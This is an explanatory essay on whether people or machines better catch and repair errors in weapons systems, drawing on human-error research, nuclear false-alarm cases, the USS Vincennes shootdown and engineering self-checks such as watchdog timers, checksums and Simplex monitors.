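# Whether machines can match people at catching and correcting errors in weapons systems

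## What counts as catching and repairing an error in a weapon

Armed forces have for decades used weapons that rely partly on software to find and attack targets. A typical example is a ship's anti-missile gun. A radar detects the incoming missile, a computer works out its course, and the gun fires before a sailor could react. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that people supervise without having to trigger each shot. Newer software can also identify tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds. Much of this software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

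In 2003, early in the Iraq War, the US Patriot air-defence system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. A common argument for keeping a person to check the software's decisions before a weapon fires is that people notice and repair errors that machines miss. This is a claim about performance, so one can test it for any given weapon by counting the errors that people and machines catch and repair, provided everyone uses the same definitions.

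An error is a wrong internal state or output, such as a friendly aircraft marked as hostile, whether or not harm follows. Harm here means an unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the operator did not mean to attack. Detection means that a person or a machine notices something wrong before the harm occurs, so an engineer who finds the bug a week after the aircraft is shot down has not detected the error in this sense. Recovery means returning the system, in the time available, to a correct state (the aircraft is marked as friendly again) or to a safe one (the weapon holds fire). *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, makes a similar distinction between a failure, which is any loss of intended function, and an accident, which is a failure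 that ends in unintended harm to people.

### From sensing to attack

Suppose an air-defence battery classifies 10,000 friendly tracks a year and wrongly marks 1 in 100 of them as hostile. A track is the record that software builds from successive radar returns that seem to come from one object. The battery and its error rate are invented, and the rate is far too high to be acceptable in a real weapon, but it makes the arithmetic easy. The battery fires at anything marked hostile unless a person or a second piece of software stops it, so without that check, each of its 100 wrong marks a year would lead to an attack on a friendly aircraft.

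Between the first radar return and the end of an attack lie six steps, and something can go wrong at each.

| Step | What happens | An error that can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The radar separates an object from background noise | A flock of birds registers as an aircraft |
| Track | Software joins successive returns into one path | Two aircraft cross and the software swaps their identities |
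| Classify | Software labels the track friendly, hostile or unknown | A friendly jet in a steep descent gets the label "hostile" |
| Decide | A person or the software chooses whether and when to fire | The battery commits to a target that has already turned away |
| Engage | The missile launches and homes in | The missile's seeker locks on to a different aircraft nearby |
| Assess | The crew or the software judges the result | A downed friendly aircraft goes into the log as a success |

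Errors at one step in this table carry into the steps below it. If the software swaps two identities at the tracking step, the classifier may work perfectly and still label the wrong aircraft "hostile." An operator at the decision step sees that label but no sign of the swap.

Even when a person makes the decision at the fourth step, software can carry out the others. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets policy for such weapons, still classes a system as "semi-autonomous" when software acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, ranks them, times the shot and guides the missile to the target, as long as the operator still chooses the target.

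Militaries also use software outside the weapon. Decision support systems sift intelligence and recommend courses of action or targets to a human planner. A wrong recommendation is also a classification error, though it may come hours before a pilot takes off. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI will not always transfer to another, so debate should name the particular system. Similarly, how often planners catch a bad recommendation over an afternoon tells us little about how often a battery crew catches a bad label in ten seconds.

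### Six sources of error

The cause of an error is distinct from where it appears. Three of the causes lie in how people built the system or how it has worn. A hardware fault is a physical breakdown, such as a failing radar receiver. A software defect is a mistake in the code, such as a routine that mishandles tracks crossing due north. A wrong specification is harder to see because the code does exactly what the designers asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing. For example, they may have told the battery to treat as hostile any aircraft that fails to answer an identification signal, forgetting that friendly aircraft can have broken transponders.

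The remaining causes come from the world in which the weapon operates. In a misclassification, the sensors work and the code runs as written, but the system mislabels an object that resembles something else. A sound system can also make errors because its data are stale or false, as when a battery has yesterday's list of safe flight corridors and today's friendly aircraft fly outside them. Enemy deception includes decoys, jamming and fake signals. It overlaps with misclassification, since a decoy works by being misclassified, but it is a separate category because an enemy, unlike nature, searches for inputs that fool the classifier and will reuse those that work.

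These sources of error leave different traces. A failing receiver may go silent or give impossible readings, which a simple check can detect, but a wrong specification may leave no trace because every component is working as built. UNIDIR also observes that a weapon that has failed may keep functioning, but in a very altered way.

The Department of Defense's longer list of causes of failure includes malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Most of these fit fairly easily under the six headings. The list also includes human error and faulty interaction between human and machine, which matter for the comparison because a person whose job is to catch the machine's errors will also make some.

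### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when they must approve each attack before the weapon can carry it out. A person is *on the loop* when the weapon attacks by itself while they watch and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

The three arrangements differ most clearly when the operator does nothing. If an operator in the loop is distracted or undecided, the battery does not fire, which spares a friendly aircraft but lets a real attacker through. If the operator is on the loop, the same inaction lets the battery fire. If the operator is out of the loop, their attention makes no difference, and only the machine can catch and repair an error.

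Official categories match these phrases only roughly. The Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that a human supervisor can override, so a person on the loop is supervising an autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as "that flight of aircraft" but not "aircraft of that model". A "fire and forget" missile can also count as semi-autonomous, although nobody can call it back after launch, because the category depends on who chose the target and not on whether anyone can still repair a mistake.

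Department policy already allows autonomous weapons more readily when time is short. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but the Department exempts supervised systems that target equipment rather than people to defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks. The invented battery has a similar job.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now envisions moving from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational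 decisions. Both statements could be true, depending on which decisions count as critical. The 2023 definitions may also change. A Spanish version of the story, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

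A person can be in the loop without controlling anything. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. If each press fires a weapon, that person has fired it but has exercised no judgement and could not have caught any error.

This person lacks what is usually called *meaningful human control*. Horowitz and Scharre trace the phrase to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaigning organisation Article 36. The paper was a reply to the UK government, which had promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had also written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission,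 so a promise of "human control" excludes very little. It asked for meaningful control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements: the operator has adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a human takes a positive action to start the attack; and those responsible are accountable for the outcome.

By 2014 UNIDIR was noting that people had dropped "over individual attacks" from the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether the human should control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) tried to define the phrase for diplomats meeting in Geneva. They started from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly considered unacceptable, and that a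 human who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not exercise that control. From these they derived four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability.

The third of these bears directly on catching errors. Roff and Moyes accept that some systems will run faster than people can, and in such cases they ask for timely intervention "by either another system, process, or human". So even a framework built to defend human control does not require a human to catch every error. People also want control for other reasons, such as moral responsibility, that counting errors cannot settle.

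### The formula for the comparison

Let *p* be the error rate, *d* the share of errors that the safeguard detects, and *r* the share of detected errors that it repairs in time. An error becomes harmless only if both things happen, detection and then repair, so the safeguard removes a share *d* × *r* of all errors. What remains is

harmful error rate = *p* × (1 − *d* × *r*)

If *p* is 0.01, as in the battery, and *d* and *r* have illustrative values of 0.9 and 0.5, the rate of attacks on friendly aircraft is 0.01 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.0055, or 55 for every 10,000 friendly tracks. The safeguard misses 10 of the 100 wrong marks. It detects the other 90 but repairs only 45 of them before the missile arrives.

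Most of the harm here comes from errors that somebody noticed. Perfect detection would still leave 50 of the 55 friendly aircraft under attack, whereas raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 would leave 19. A finding that people notice nine errors in ten is therefore of little use until someone has also measured how many they can repair in time. A safeguard that detects fewer errors can even prevent more attacks. If a software monitor detected only 60 per cent of the errors but repaired 95 per cent of those, 43 friendly aircraft would come under attack instead of 55.

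The formula simplifies by treating every unrepaired error as harmful, although some wrongly marked aircraft will fly out of range before the battery fires. It also uses a *d* averaged over all six sources of error, so a checker that catches nearly every hardware fault but almost no decoys will have an excellent *d* in peacetime and a poor one in war, when decoys are more common.

A larger omission from the formula is the false alarm, when the checker stops a correct action. Suppose the battery's safeguard tosses a coin in time to act and holds fire on tails. It stops half of the 100 wrong attacks and leaves 50, fewer than the 55 left by the attentive safeguard. It also stops half of the shots at real attackers. A checker that stopped every shot would do even better by the formula, with *d* and *r* both at 1 and no harmful errors, but it would defend nothing. The Department of Defense guards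 against this reading in its definition, where minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

Any value of *d* therefore needs to be reported with the checker's false-alarm rate, the share of correct hostile marks that it wrongly stops. Holding fire protects a friendly jet, but it endangers the people the battery is defending if the track is a real missile. Comparing a person with a machine is fair only if both have the same false-alarm rate, or if someone has specified how many missed attackers a saved friendly aircraft is worth.

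There are three competing claims about these numbers: that people are the better safeguard, that machines can be, and that the combination can be worse than either alone, for instance if each relies on the other to do the checking.

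## Establishing how well people catch errors

To assess the claim that people catch what machines miss, we need values of *d* and *r* for people. Researchers have been measuring both since the 1960s in laboratories, hospitals, control rooms and cockpits. People noticed nearly nine in ten of their own errors in one experiment and none in one hospital. Much of this variation depends on the kind of error, because people notice different kinds in different ways.

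### How people notice their own errors

*Detection of Everyday Errors*, by the psychologist Abigail Sellen, draws on a diary study of nearly 600 errors and describes three ways people catch them. They notice the action itself, notice its outcome, or run into a barrier that stops them. For example, an operator at the battery who means to mark track 14 as friendly but types 41 may feel herself mistype, see the wrong symbol change colour, or find that the software refuses the command because there is no track 41.

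Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reports how the 75 people who kept error diaries for Sellen caught their errors. They noticed 39.5 per cent from the outcome, 11.2 per cent from the action itself and 7.6 per cent when they met a barrier. Another person pointed out 15.6 per cent. The rest were lapses of memory, which Sellen set aside because people notice them in a different way.

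People therefore most often catch errors by noticing the outcome, which is a problem for weapons operators. If the first visible outcome of a wrong mark is a burning aircraft, noticing it comes too late to count as detection. Operators can catch errors this way only if the system shows an earlier consequence, such as a launcher turning towards the wrong part of the sky.

The psychologist James Reason divided errors by where they arise. In a *slip* the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, as with the mistyped track number. In a *lapse* the person forgets a step. In a *mistake* the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. An operator who wrongly concludes that a friendly jet is attacking has made a mistake, and so has a control-room crew that misdiagnoses a fault.

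Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, explain that people notice errors by comparing what happened with what they intended. This comparison exposes a slip, often within a second, because the action differs from the intention, but it doesn't expose a mistake, because the action matches the intention. An operator who wrongly believes that a jet is hostile marks it hostile, sees the word "hostile" on the screen and has no reason to look again. Only an unexpected outcome, a barrier or another person can reveal the error.

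### Rates measured in the laboratory

Carl Martin Allwood tested how well people catch their own errors in 1984 by asking 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. By Alexander's account, they detected 69 per cent of their errors overall, including 87 per cent of execution errors (roughly, slips) but only 52 per cent of errors in choosing a solution method (mistakes).

The overall figure of 69 per cent depends on the task as much as on the people, because 62 per cent of their errors were execution errors, which are easier to catch than wrong methods. If four errors in five were wrong methods, the same two rates would give an overall *d* of 59 per cent, even though the people would be just as good at checking.

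In 1987 Antonio Rizzo and colleagues asked another 16 people to find and combine items in a database. The participants made 1,277 errors and caught 1,097 of them, or 86 per cent. In one version of the task they missed only 5 per cent of their slips and lapses but 32 per cent of the mistakes they made when working out something new. In the other version the figures were 16 and 18 per cent. So slips are usually easier to catch, but how much easier depends heavily on the task.

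Pierre Doireau, Laurence Wioland and René Amalberti studied pilots' errors in 1997 and, unusually, tested onlookers as well. According to Blavier and colleagues' account of the results, people corrected about 90 per cent of the errors they noticed in themselves, which is a measurement of *r*. People watching someone else detected only about 30 per cent of errors. Onlookers found mistakes easier to spot than slips, the reverse of what happens when people check themselves. This is presumably because an onlooker doesn't share the wrong intention behind a mistake, but also can't feel the wrong key under their finger when someone else slips.

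These figures are well below what some advocates of human recovery assume. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a person fails at a task 5 per cent of the time and fails to recover from 5 per cent of those failures, leaving a failure rate of 0.25 per cent. In the battery's terms, *d* × *r* is 0.95. If Allwood's subjects had repaired every error they noticed, their *d* × *r* would have been 0.69. With the same initial failure rate, that would leave 1.55 per cent, about six times the rate in the example. For their wrong methods alone, the remaining rate would have been 2.4 per cent, nearly ten times the rate in the example.

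### Wrong diagnoses in the control room

Solving statistics problems is very different from handling an emergency. The best-known evidence from a closer setting is David Woods's 1984 analysis of how 23 experienced nuclear power-plant crews handled 99 simulated emergencies built around eight kinds of event. He separated failures of execution, such as operating the wrong control, from failures to identify the state of the plant. According to Reason's summary in *Human Error* (1990), the crews caught about half of their execution errors, but none of the operators who misdiagnosed the plant noticed the error until someone new came in and pointed it out.

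Woods attributed this to fixation, in which operators who had settled on an explanation kept to it even as contrary evidence accumulated. Van Eekhout saw something similar in 1981 when he tested 36 marine engineers on faults in a simulated supertanker engine room. They tended to rely on evidence that fitted their idea and finish the task without looking for evidence against it.

The newcomer need not be a stranger. In *Behind Human Error*, a book of 1994, Woods and his co-authors drew together several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies and found that corrections of wrong assessments came primarily from other crew members who brought a fresh point of view. What seems to matter is that the second person has not already accepted the first person's story. Two operators who have spent an hour agreeing about the same screen may be little better than one. (Calculating how much a second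 checker adds when both can be wrong together is a separate problem.)

Someone new to a problem also needs time to catch an error. A supervisor walking into a control room can spend five minutes asking why a valve is open, but a second officer at the battery may have ten seconds to look at the track, hear the first operator's view and disagree with it. Woods's results show that people can correct a wrong diagnosis, but not that they can do it that quickly.

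Outside Woods's simulator, people do sometimes catch their own wrong diagnoses. Alexander studied 245 incidents that airline pilots had reported to a confidential US database. Where she could tell who had caught the error, air traffic controllers had caught 53 per cent, the pilot who made it 24 per cent, the other pilot 19 per cent and ground staff the rest. But among 24 errors that arose from reasoning about an unfamiliar problem, the pilot who made the error caught half. This sample is small and includes only errors that somebody noticed, because unnoticed errors would not have been reported.

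Procedure can also matter, and some of what looks like human vigilance is people following a checklist. In her data, routine checks exposed 31 per cent of the 120 errors that pilots caught in the cockpit, more than anything else did. In Allwood's experiment, where no rule required people to check, routine checks exposed 2 per cent of execution errors and 5 per cent of wrong methods.

### What airline crews do on normal flights

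Accident investigators often blame pilots, and Alexander cites the common estimate that human error contributes to 75 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. But this estimate covers only flights that had accidents, so it leaves out any flights on which people caught errors in time.

Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA supported this reply with numbers in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). They used line observations, in which a trained observer rides in the cockpit on an ordinary flight and records what the crew does. An earlier government and industry review of such observations had found that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of normal flights. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's airlines flew about 244 million jet departures and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80 per cent of those accidents, it contributed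 to about 310. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20 per cent of the departures, they did so on about 49 million flights, or roughly 157,000 for each accident involving human error.

This is a useful correction, but the crew did not prevent an accident on all 49 million flights. Many malfunctions are minor, such as a dead cabin light, and the aircraft would have landed safely whatever the crew did. In other cases a warning light or message alerts the pilots, so the machine detects the fault and the pilots recover from it. To get *d* × *r* from these data, somebody would have to count the malfunctions that would have ended in harm without the crew, and then work out the share of those that the crew both noticed and dealt with. The 20 per cent figure shows that people do a great deal of repair work that accident reports leave out, but not how often they fail at it.

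Crews have also practised for many of these malfunctions. Stephen Casner and two colleagues put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator and gave them emergencies as they are usually presented in training. All 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies came up in circumstances the pilots had not met in training, they often struggled or made critical errors. A baseline for the battery taken from a scheduled drill would have the same flaw as the familiar simulator tests, because the crew would know that something was about to go wrong, and probably what.

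### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

The military stories people tell in favour of human checking are mostly about nuclear warning systems. In each one, we can identify information the person had and the machine lacked.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a large Soviet missile strike on its way. The same picture appeared at other American command centres. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers meanwhile contacted the radar and satellite stations that would have seen the missiles first. The stations had detected nothing, and within about six minutes the officers concluded that the warning was false. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system.

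The officers caught the error by checking the sensors directly, not by reasoning better than the computer. They could telephone to ask whether any radar had detected the missiles, while the software that generated the display had no way to check.

On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles shown kept changing in ways that made no sense for a real attack, displays in different command centres disagreed, and the sensor stations reported no launches, so the duty officers decided the warning was false. The false warning recurred three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a failed computer chip worth less than a dollar, which had been putting 2s in place of zeros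 in messages that should have reported no missiles.

Here too, comparing sources exposed the error. Knowing that two screens fed with the same facts should agree took no special human insight, and a program could have compared them. The people caught the error partly because the designers had left out this obvious check.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received warnings from early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

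Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the warning false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, though it could not have seen the missiles until they rose above the horizon. The first reason is the most interesting because it came from outside the warning system. Petrov considered whether an enemy would attack in this way, while the satellites measured flashes of light.

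That is evidence that people can bring in context that nobody thought to put into the machine. But the inference was risky, because an enemy who wanted to destroy a few command bunkers by surprise might well launch five missiles, and an officer using Petrov's rule would dismiss them. Petrov himself was not sure. He also told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. If he was right about them, his decision is weak evidence of how duty officers in general would act.

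### When people introduce the error or keep it

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show the plane climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian transponder code.

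One of the crew picked up a military identification code and attributed it to the airliner, though it probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Someone reported the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The crew sent warnings by radio and got no reply. As the aircraft came closer, men at their consoles called out that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, but the system's data showed it climbing. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the captain fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

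The US Navy's investigators thought that stress, fixation and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the numbers as one. Operators in the control rooms Woods described made the same kind of misdiagnosis. The display did not help, since it gave the altitude as a figure and left the operators to work out whether it was rising or falling. Even so, the system had the correct information, and the crew misread it.

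*Vincennes* exposes a gap in the formula for the battery, which counts the errors that a safeguard removes but not the ones it adds. Let *e* be the share of correctly marked friendly aircraft that the person turns into targets. Then

harmful error rate = *p* × (1 − *d* × *r*) + (1 − *p*) × *e*

With the earlier values for *p*, *d* and *r*, the battery attacks 55 friendly aircraft for every 10,000 friendly tracks. If the operator also misreads 1 in 1,000 of the 9,900 tracks that the software got right, that adds about 10, for a total of 65. Because correct marks far outnumber wrong ones, a small *e* can undo much of the benefit of a high *d*. Designers can prevent these extra attacks by letting the operator stop attacks but not start them, but the operator then can't engage a real attacker that the software has missed.

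People can also fail to catch an error made by other people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. They were twenty hours into a firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

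Ramos did what a careful checker should do. He had three reports that agreed, but he lacked information that would have contradicted them, such as a reliable position for every friendly soldier. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

Ramos nevertheless concludes that a person should make the lethal decision in close ground combat. He argues that a soldier looking at a child crouched by a road must judge intent from context and behaviour, whereas software only compares the image with patterns it has learned. That may be true, but his own case doesn't support it very well, since a human made the mistaken judgement that day. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude and open ocean. Air-defence batteries often operate in similar settings, although the sky can become cluttered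 when airliners and fighters share an airport, as in the case of Flight 655.

### Why stories of rescue give no rate

Stories about operators who saved a friendly jet don't show how often crews catch errors. Suppose the crew of one battery catches 90 of its 100 wrong marks in a year, and the crew of another catches 10. Each crew will have at least one such story, and the stories will sound the same. Telling the crews apart requires counting the misses as well, including those that did no harm and so never became stories.

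A 1962 hospital study gives some idea of how many misses can disappear in this way. An observer watched nine nurses give out medication and recorded 93 errors. According to Alexander, the nurses noticed none of them. From this sample, the researchers estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 errors a year. Staff had filed 36 error reports, so anyone relying on those reports would have thought errors were rare.

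Sellen's diaries have the same limitation, since people can't write down errors they never discover. The diaries can show how people notice errors, but not what share of their errors they notice.

Accident reports lead readers to underestimate how well people catch errors, while accounts of Petrov lead them to overestimate it. *Behind Human Error*, by Woods and co-authors, cites the engineer Jens Rasmussen's point that the "human error" counted in incident reports is only the error that nobody caught in time. Combining the two kinds of record does not cancel the biases, because nobody knows how many routine catches and harmless misses are missing from both.

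The nuclear cases have two further problems. If officers had believed a false warning and their leaders had launched missiles in response, historians might not have survived to record the mistake. Also, no real missile attack took place on any of these dates, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right in 1979, 1980 and 1983. The record therefore includes false warnings that officers caught, but it can't be used to measure how often they would mistake a real warning for a false one.

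Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge Petrov's decision. If five real missiles had arrived, textbooks would now use his reasoning as a classic example of explaining away evidence.

### A fair baseline for the battery

To get a usable baseline, a tester must know the truth about every track, including the ones nobody questions. The simplest way is to mix wrong marks into simulated tracks during ordinary shifts, without telling the crew when or how many. The tracks must also include real attackers. The nurses showed why someone other than the crew should keep the log.

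The log should separate errors by cause. Here is what a year might look like for the battery, with invented counts.

| Cause of the wrong hostile mark | Wrong marks | Crew noticed | Crew repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date list of safe corridors | 40 | 32 | 24 |
| Rule that treats a silent transponder as hostile | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Friendly jet that looks like an attacker | 50 | 20 | 10 |
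| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Overall, *d* is 0.6 and *r* is 40 out of 60, or about 0.67. The crew prevents 40 attacks on friendly aircraft, and the other 60 go ahead. But the crew stops 60 per cent of the attacks that come from an old list or a bad rule, and only 20 per cent of those where the aircraft really looks hostile.

The log should also include the crew's false-alarm rate and the number of correctly marked friendly aircraft that the crew relabeled as targets. Without that number, the results would omit the kind of error made by the crew of the *Vincennes*.

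The tester should also record the time and conditions of each catch. The sample should include tired crews at the end of a night shift and mediocre crews, both in proportion to how often they will be on duty. The tester should note whether the error was caught by the operator who first accepted the mark or by a colleague seeing it for the first time, since a battery that relies on the colleague must always have one available. A separate test should measure how the same people perform after months of watching software that is nearly always right, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

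Finally, the log should record what information led to each catch. If the operators caught the out-of-date corridors by telephoning air traffic control, an engineer may be able to connect the battery to the same source. If so, a fair comparison would be between the crew and a machine with that connection.

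## Checking what ordinary hardware and software can notice about their own faults

To compare the battery's crew fairly with a machine, we need to know what the machine can catch by itself. Engineers have built self-checks into weapons for decades, and NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) sets out the standard ones. Most are simple comparisons between something the system does and something an engineer wrote down beforehand, such as a deadline, a total or a permitted range.

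### Routine self-checks

A *built-in test* is a routine that a system runs to check its own parts. When the battery powers up, its computer might write a pattern into each memory cell and read it back, then send a test pulse through the radar receiver. NATO asks for tests like these at power-up and at intervals afterwards, and for a test of the relevant parts immediately before any safety-related operation. These tests are good at finding broken hardware, but they can't reveal that a target is a decoy, because a working receiver picks up decoys too.

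Tests of hardware also vary widely in quality. *Electronic Combat* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, says that a new tester for the electronic self-protection systems of F-15C and F/A-18C fighters identified many more faults than the existing equipment did. Presumably, some aircraft that passed the old tests were faulty. Tests can also report faults that don't exist. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective’* reports that a newer electronic-warfare suite for the F-15 produced a significant number of built-in-test false alarms during test flights, although the Pentagon's testers noted later improvement.

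A *watchdog timer* is a countdown that the main program has to keep restarting. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the timer forces the computer into a safe state. For example, the program might restart a 200-millisecond timer every 50 milliseconds. NATO's guidance warns against putting the restart command inside a small loop, since a program stuck in that loop would keep restarting the timer. The timer must also keep working if the computer's main clock fails. A watchdog catches freezes caused by software defects or hardware faults, but it doesn't catch wrong answers from a program that still restarts the timer on schedule.

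A *checksum* is a number calculated from a block of data and stored or sent with it, so that the receiver can repeat the calculation and compare the results. The simplest checksum is the sum of the values. For example, 12, 7 and 30 add up to 49. If the 7 arrives as a 9, the total is 51 and the receiver rejects the message. But if the 30 also arrives as a 28, the total is 49 again and the receiver accepts the message. A cyclic redundancy check, which uses the remainder from a kind of long division, catches many combinations of errors that a plain sum misses, and NATO's guidance calls for one where practical. A checksum could have exposed the faulty chip behind the false warning of June 1980, provided the computer calculated it before the data reached the chip.

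Checksums show only that data have not changed. Yesterday's list of safe flight corridors still has a valid checksum even if the corridors have since changed, and an enemy who knows the formula can calculate one for a fake message.

*Range and plausibility checks* compare a value with what is physically or logically possible. The battery's software could reject a track that jumps 30 kilometres between radar sweeps, or a corridor list with the wrong date. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) describes a failure on the European rocket Ariane 5, which lacked such a check. The rocket's software tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The number was larger, so the conversion failed. A range check would have detected the problem, but someone would still have had to decide what the rocket should do next.

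Plausibility checks can also catch some misclassifications, such as an object labelled a ballistic missile but flying at the speed of a light aircraft. They work less well against an enemy, who will build decoys that fly at plausible speeds.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

All these checks detect particular symptoms. The *Simplex* design is instead meant to handle failures of the main software that nobody has predicted. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, although nobody can guarantee its behaviour. A much simpler safe controller stands by. A monitor tracks the state of the system and switches to the safe controller when the system gets close to an unsafe state.

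The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the system. Nesti and colleagues built one such system for a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright by swinging the arm beneath it. They calculated the set of positions and speeds from which the safe controller is certain to bring the pole back upright, and the monitor is meant to keep the pendulum within that set. They also tested a small rover, but it was harder to write equations covering every dangerous situation for it, so they used a "safety envelope", which can limit speed and distance from obstacles, for example. The fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component in both systems, but the researchers had to design a separate switching rule for each.

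On the battery, the complex controller could be a learned classifier that proposes shots. The monitor could be a short program that blocks any shot into a corridor open to airliners, and the safe controller could hold fire. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller does not have to do everything the complex one does. This makes the design practical, because engineers can verify a few hundred lines of code much more thoroughly than a large neural network.

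The simplicity has drawbacks in a weapon. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that some switching checks become conservative when the mathematical guarantees behind them are restrictive, and that those guarantees must be accurate. In the battery's terms, a conservative monitor has a high false-alarm rate.

A monitor also enforces only the property its designers specified. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work on such monitors has mainly dealt with vehicle safety, such as avoiding collisions, rather than whether a command serves the mission. A similar monitor on an armed drone could keep the drone inside its assigned area and clear of the ground but fail to stop it from attacking the wrong truck.

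The table shows which of the six sources of error each check can catch.

| Source of error | Built-in test | Watchdog timer | Checksum | Plausibility check | Simplex monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | Often | If the computer stops | If data change | If readings are impossible | If a limit is at risk |
| Software defect | Rarely | If the program freezes | If it overwrites protected data | If outputs are impossible | If a limit is at risk |
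| Wrong specification | No | No | No | Not in its own rules | Not in its own limits |
| Misclassification | No | No | No | If the label contradicts the track | If a limit is at risk |
| Stale or false data | No | No | If data changed on the way | If dates or values look wrong | If the monitor has better data |
| Enemy deception | No | No | Only crude tampering | Only crude decoys | If the monitor has better data |

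(Running two copies of a computer and comparing their outputs is a further check, but its value depends on how often both copies fail together.)

### Measuring coverage by causing faults

*Coverage* is the share of faults that a check detects. Engineers measure it with *fault injection*, which means causing faults on purpose and counting how many the check catches. They might flip bits in memory, disconnect a sensor or delay a message.

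*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm meant to grasp space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, such as avoiding collisions and applying the right force, and used monitors to check requirements while the system ran. The monitors detected injected faults. But some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation did not match what the physical hardware could do, so a coverage figure from a simulator may not hold for the real machine.

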